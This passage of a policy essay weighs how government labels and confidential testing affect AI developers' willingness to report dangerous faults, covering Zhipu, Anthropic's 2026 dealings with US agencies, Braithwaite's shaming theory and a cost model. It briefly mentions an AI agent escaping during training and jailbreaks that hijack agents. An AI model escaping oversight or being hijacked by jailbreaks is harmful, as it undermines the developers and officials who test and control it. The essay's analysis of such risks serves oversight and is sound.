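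The design would be difficult to copy for AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, so an anonymous account of a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the world's most capable models, so readers could more easily guess the source of an anonymous account of an agent escaping during training. NASA also has no stake in punishing pilots, whereas CAISI is part of the department that imposed the June export controls, and its staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

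The October practices are voluntary guidance, so they cannot stop the Pentagon or the Commerce Department from acting against a developer after it reports a near-miss. A promise of leniency would need a law, or at least a rule like the FAA's that binds every agency with the power to punish.

### Zhipu after the export restrictions

The case of Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, is a partial test of how a company behaves when a government punishes it after it has cooperated. In May 2024 Zhipu was one of 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, these included a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks the companies could not sufficiently reduce. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise China's military, so suppliers now need a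 licence to send it American technology.

Zhipu missed its next deadline. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. In March, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American research group METR, included Zhipu among seven signatories that had not published one. But France's Mistral AI, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had also signed in Seoul and were just as late, and the United States had restricted none of them. Zhipu may therefore have missed the deadline even without the export restriction.

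Other Chinese developers were not deterred either. MLex (2025) reports that MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, weeks after the United States restricted Zhipu. Zhipu had already been among the first to sign a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Chinese and American companies' promises as becoming more similar that January.

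Zhipu's later safety work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 has not improved its standing in Washington. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China devoted an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

Being on the Entity List harms a company far more than a label would, yet it did not visibly reduce Zhipu's public commitments. So a label alone is unlikely to stop companies from signing pledges. Zhipu's public promises don't show whether it would tell American officials about a dangerous fault. The listing complicates such conversations, because an American who shares controlled technology with Zhipu without a licence may break the law.

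### Why Anthropic kept cooperating

Anthropic is a better test because it worked with the American government before the Pentagon labelled it. The two sides fought in court all year but kept working together.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk | Sued, while its work with CAISI continued |
| From late April | Officials prepared the executive order on testing | Worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies |
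| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | Switched off two models and criticised the process |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifted the controls | Promised more access, information and staff |
| September 25 | An appeals court upheld the supply chain designation | Signed the Joint Commitment with President Trump four days later |
| December 3 | Officials met the companies that had signed | Accepted deadlines for internal controls and an outside auditor |

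In June Anthropic promised designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside them, computing power for government tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Some of this extended work already under way. On December 3 Anthropic and the other companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

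These events count against the claim that a labelled developer will withdraw. Anthropic might have kept cooperating for several reasons, which have different implications for other developers. It dealt with different parts of the government, and the officials who tested its models were not the ones who had called it a risk. It also wanted the export controls lifted, so it made its June promises partly to get two products back on sale. And it had long argued for regulation. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the government to codify a review process because they disliked case-by-case decisions. A developer that did not want rules would have less reason to help write them.

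Developers also benefit from official tests. Anthropic could tell customers that CAISI had a high opinion of its safeguards, which was more convincing than its own opinion of them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

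Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it chose not to mention. A company that lost trust in officials could keep every public promise but stop volunteering awkward findings, and the table would look the same. Developers may also stay away for reasons other than a label. Meta is not among the five companies with CAISI agreements, though the Pentagon never called it a security risk. DeepSeek, by contrast, paid for an outside assessment after two CAISI reports, but it chose the tester itself.

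American AI developers have not joined forces to defy the labeller, as some blacklisted governments did.

### The confidential alternative

Under Executive Order 14409, officials use classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and they don't announce the results. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

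In the cost model, this secrecy lowers *a*. It also lets officials discuss a dangerous ability in detail without teaching attackers about it, and lets developers fix faults before outsiders can exploit them. But the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

The protection is weaker than the one pilots have. The White House order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property safeguards, but under one of its clauses it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. It also doesn't forbid other agencies from acting on what the tests reveal. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order.

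Officials then kept the framework for these reviews secret too. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the details were final and that Anthropic was invited to discuss them the next day. According to Semafor, officials told a handful of companies at that meeting that they would not publish the framework. They also planned a public event to promote it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

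Keeping one company's results secret protects a developer that cooperates, but keeping the rules secret can discourage cooperation, because it leaves developers guessing and favours those that officials choose to brief. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also describes a letter from more than 25 organisations of the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

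A small developer can ask officials whether its model qualifies, but it would have to ask without knowing what might follow from the answer. Large companies with lawyers in Washington can accept that risk more easily.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the tests are any good, whether officials treat companies equally, or whether a dangerous model passed. The Center for American Progress imagines a president delaying one company's model while letting a rival's through. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders might not find out if it had. Classified results don't help customers either, such as a bank that wants to know which agent is easiest to hijack.

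The secrecy is also incomplete. Customers noticed when OpenAI limited its launch and when Anthropic switched off its models, and could draw their own conclusions about the risk. De Mooy suggests that companies could tell customers that their models had completed the 30-day review, which would turn a confidential process into a positive label. Developers will tend to publicise good results and say nothing about bad ones, as Anthropic could with CAISI's opinion. Because customers don't know which models officials have reviewed, they can't treat silence as a warning and have only the good results to rely on.

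### Shaming that leaves a way back

Braithwaite's theory of shaming helps explain why Anthropic could work with one department while fighting another. *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) starts from the idea that people care most about the opinions of those they depend on. The effect of shaming then depends on how the disapproval ends. Reintegrative shaming condemns only the act, and ends with the community showing publicly that the matter is over. After stigmatising shaming, the offence remains the main thing people know about the offender. Offenders who have no way back into the community have less to lose, and may seek out others who reject the rule.

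Makkai and Braithwaite tested this on companies in another part of their work on Australian nursing homes. They classified inspectors by their attitudes and compared the homes' compliance at the next inspection. Homes improved after visits from inspectors who clearly disapproved of faults but treated managers with respect. They got worse by a similar amount after visits from inspectors who stigmatised them, and somewhat worse after visits from inspectors who were merely tolerant. Inspectors were not assigned at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways.

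In an experiment in Canberra in the late 1990s, police sent offenders at random either to court or to a meeting with their victims and families that followed Braithwaite's ideas. Young violent offenders who attended a meeting went on to commit fewer crimes than those who went to court, but drink-drivers who attended one committed slightly more. A meeting differs from a trial in many ways besides the kind of shaming, and the mixed result is a reason not to expect the same effect on every offender.

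The American government treated Anthropic in both ways in 2026. The June controls were severe, but they concerned a particular fault that the company could fix, and Lutnick publicly announced their withdrawal after 18 days. Anthropic called the outcome "a constructive resolution" and promised closer collaboration. The Pentagon's designation came with remarks about the company's arrogance, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in November. The comparison supports Braithwaite's view, but the Pentagon also demanded that Anthropic give up a principle, which would have been hard to accept however respectfully officials had asked.

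The theory also suggests that American shaming will have less effect on Chinese developers, because they depend less on the US government's good opinion. When Lutnick referred to "adversary AI", DeepSeek had customers, investors and officials in China who did not share his view.

### Private notice, published criteria and a way off the list

Officials could keep public labels while reducing the labels' harm to cooperation. Three changes to the procedure would affect the example in different ways, with amounts again in millions of dollars.

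| Procedure | What changes | Cost of telling officials | Cost of silence | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public label, no protection | a = 0.3, H = 70 | 16 | 12 | Keep quiet |
| Private notice, with time to fix the fault | a = 0.1 | 2 | 12 | Tell |
| Published criteria, minor fault | a = 0.05 | −1.5 | 12 | Tell |
| Published criteria, serious fault | a = 0.6 | 37 | 12 | Keep quiet |
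| A reliable way off the list | H = 35 | 5.5 | 8.5 | Tell |

Private notice means telling a developer about a planned label and giving it time to respond, as the EU did with governments before it published its tax blacklist. Notice also lets a developer correct a mistake before it damages anyone, but customers keep using a faulty product in the meantime. Software security researchers usually handle this problem by telling the manufacturer about a flaw in private and publishing after a fixed period, which is 90 days for Google's Project Zero team. A deadline stops a company from using notice to suppress the finding, and officials could shorten it if attackers were already exploiting the fault.

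If officials published their criteria, developers would know in advance what earns a label. De Mooy wants officials to state in unclassified form which abilities trigger a review, what evidence they need and how long they may take, with release as the default when time runs out. Anthropic and its partners have proposed something similar for jailbreaks. Their scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same thing. But companies that design the scale have an interest in keeping scores low, so officials would need to test it themselves.

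The table shows a drawback of using criteria alone. They reassure developers with minor faults, but a developer with a serious fault learns that a label is likely and so has more reason to keep quiet, even though it has the kind of information a government needs most. Criteria would therefore work better together with a promise like the FAA's, under which a developer that promptly reports an accidental fault gets milder treatment than one that hides it.

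Giving developers a way to get off the list lowers H. If a fix costs 21 and gives an 80% chance of delisting, a labelled developer expects to lose 21 plus 20% of 70, or 35. This only works if someone retests the model and publishes the result, which CAISI no longer does.

Easy delisting also weakens the threat of a label. Suppose, as before, that officials label 90% of unsafe developers and 30% of safe ones. If labels are permanent, an unsafe developer that does nothing expects to lose 63. If it spends 21 to become safe beforehand, it expects to lose 42 in total, so acting early saves it 21. With reliable delisting, it can wait and fix the fault only if it is labeled, for an expected loss of 31.5. Acting early then has an expected loss of about 25, because a safe developer labeled by mistake can usually get off the list without spending anything, so acting early saves only about 6. Officials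 could restore some of the incentive to act early by publishing a record of past labels, though a permanent record would bring back the stigma that Braithwaite warned about.
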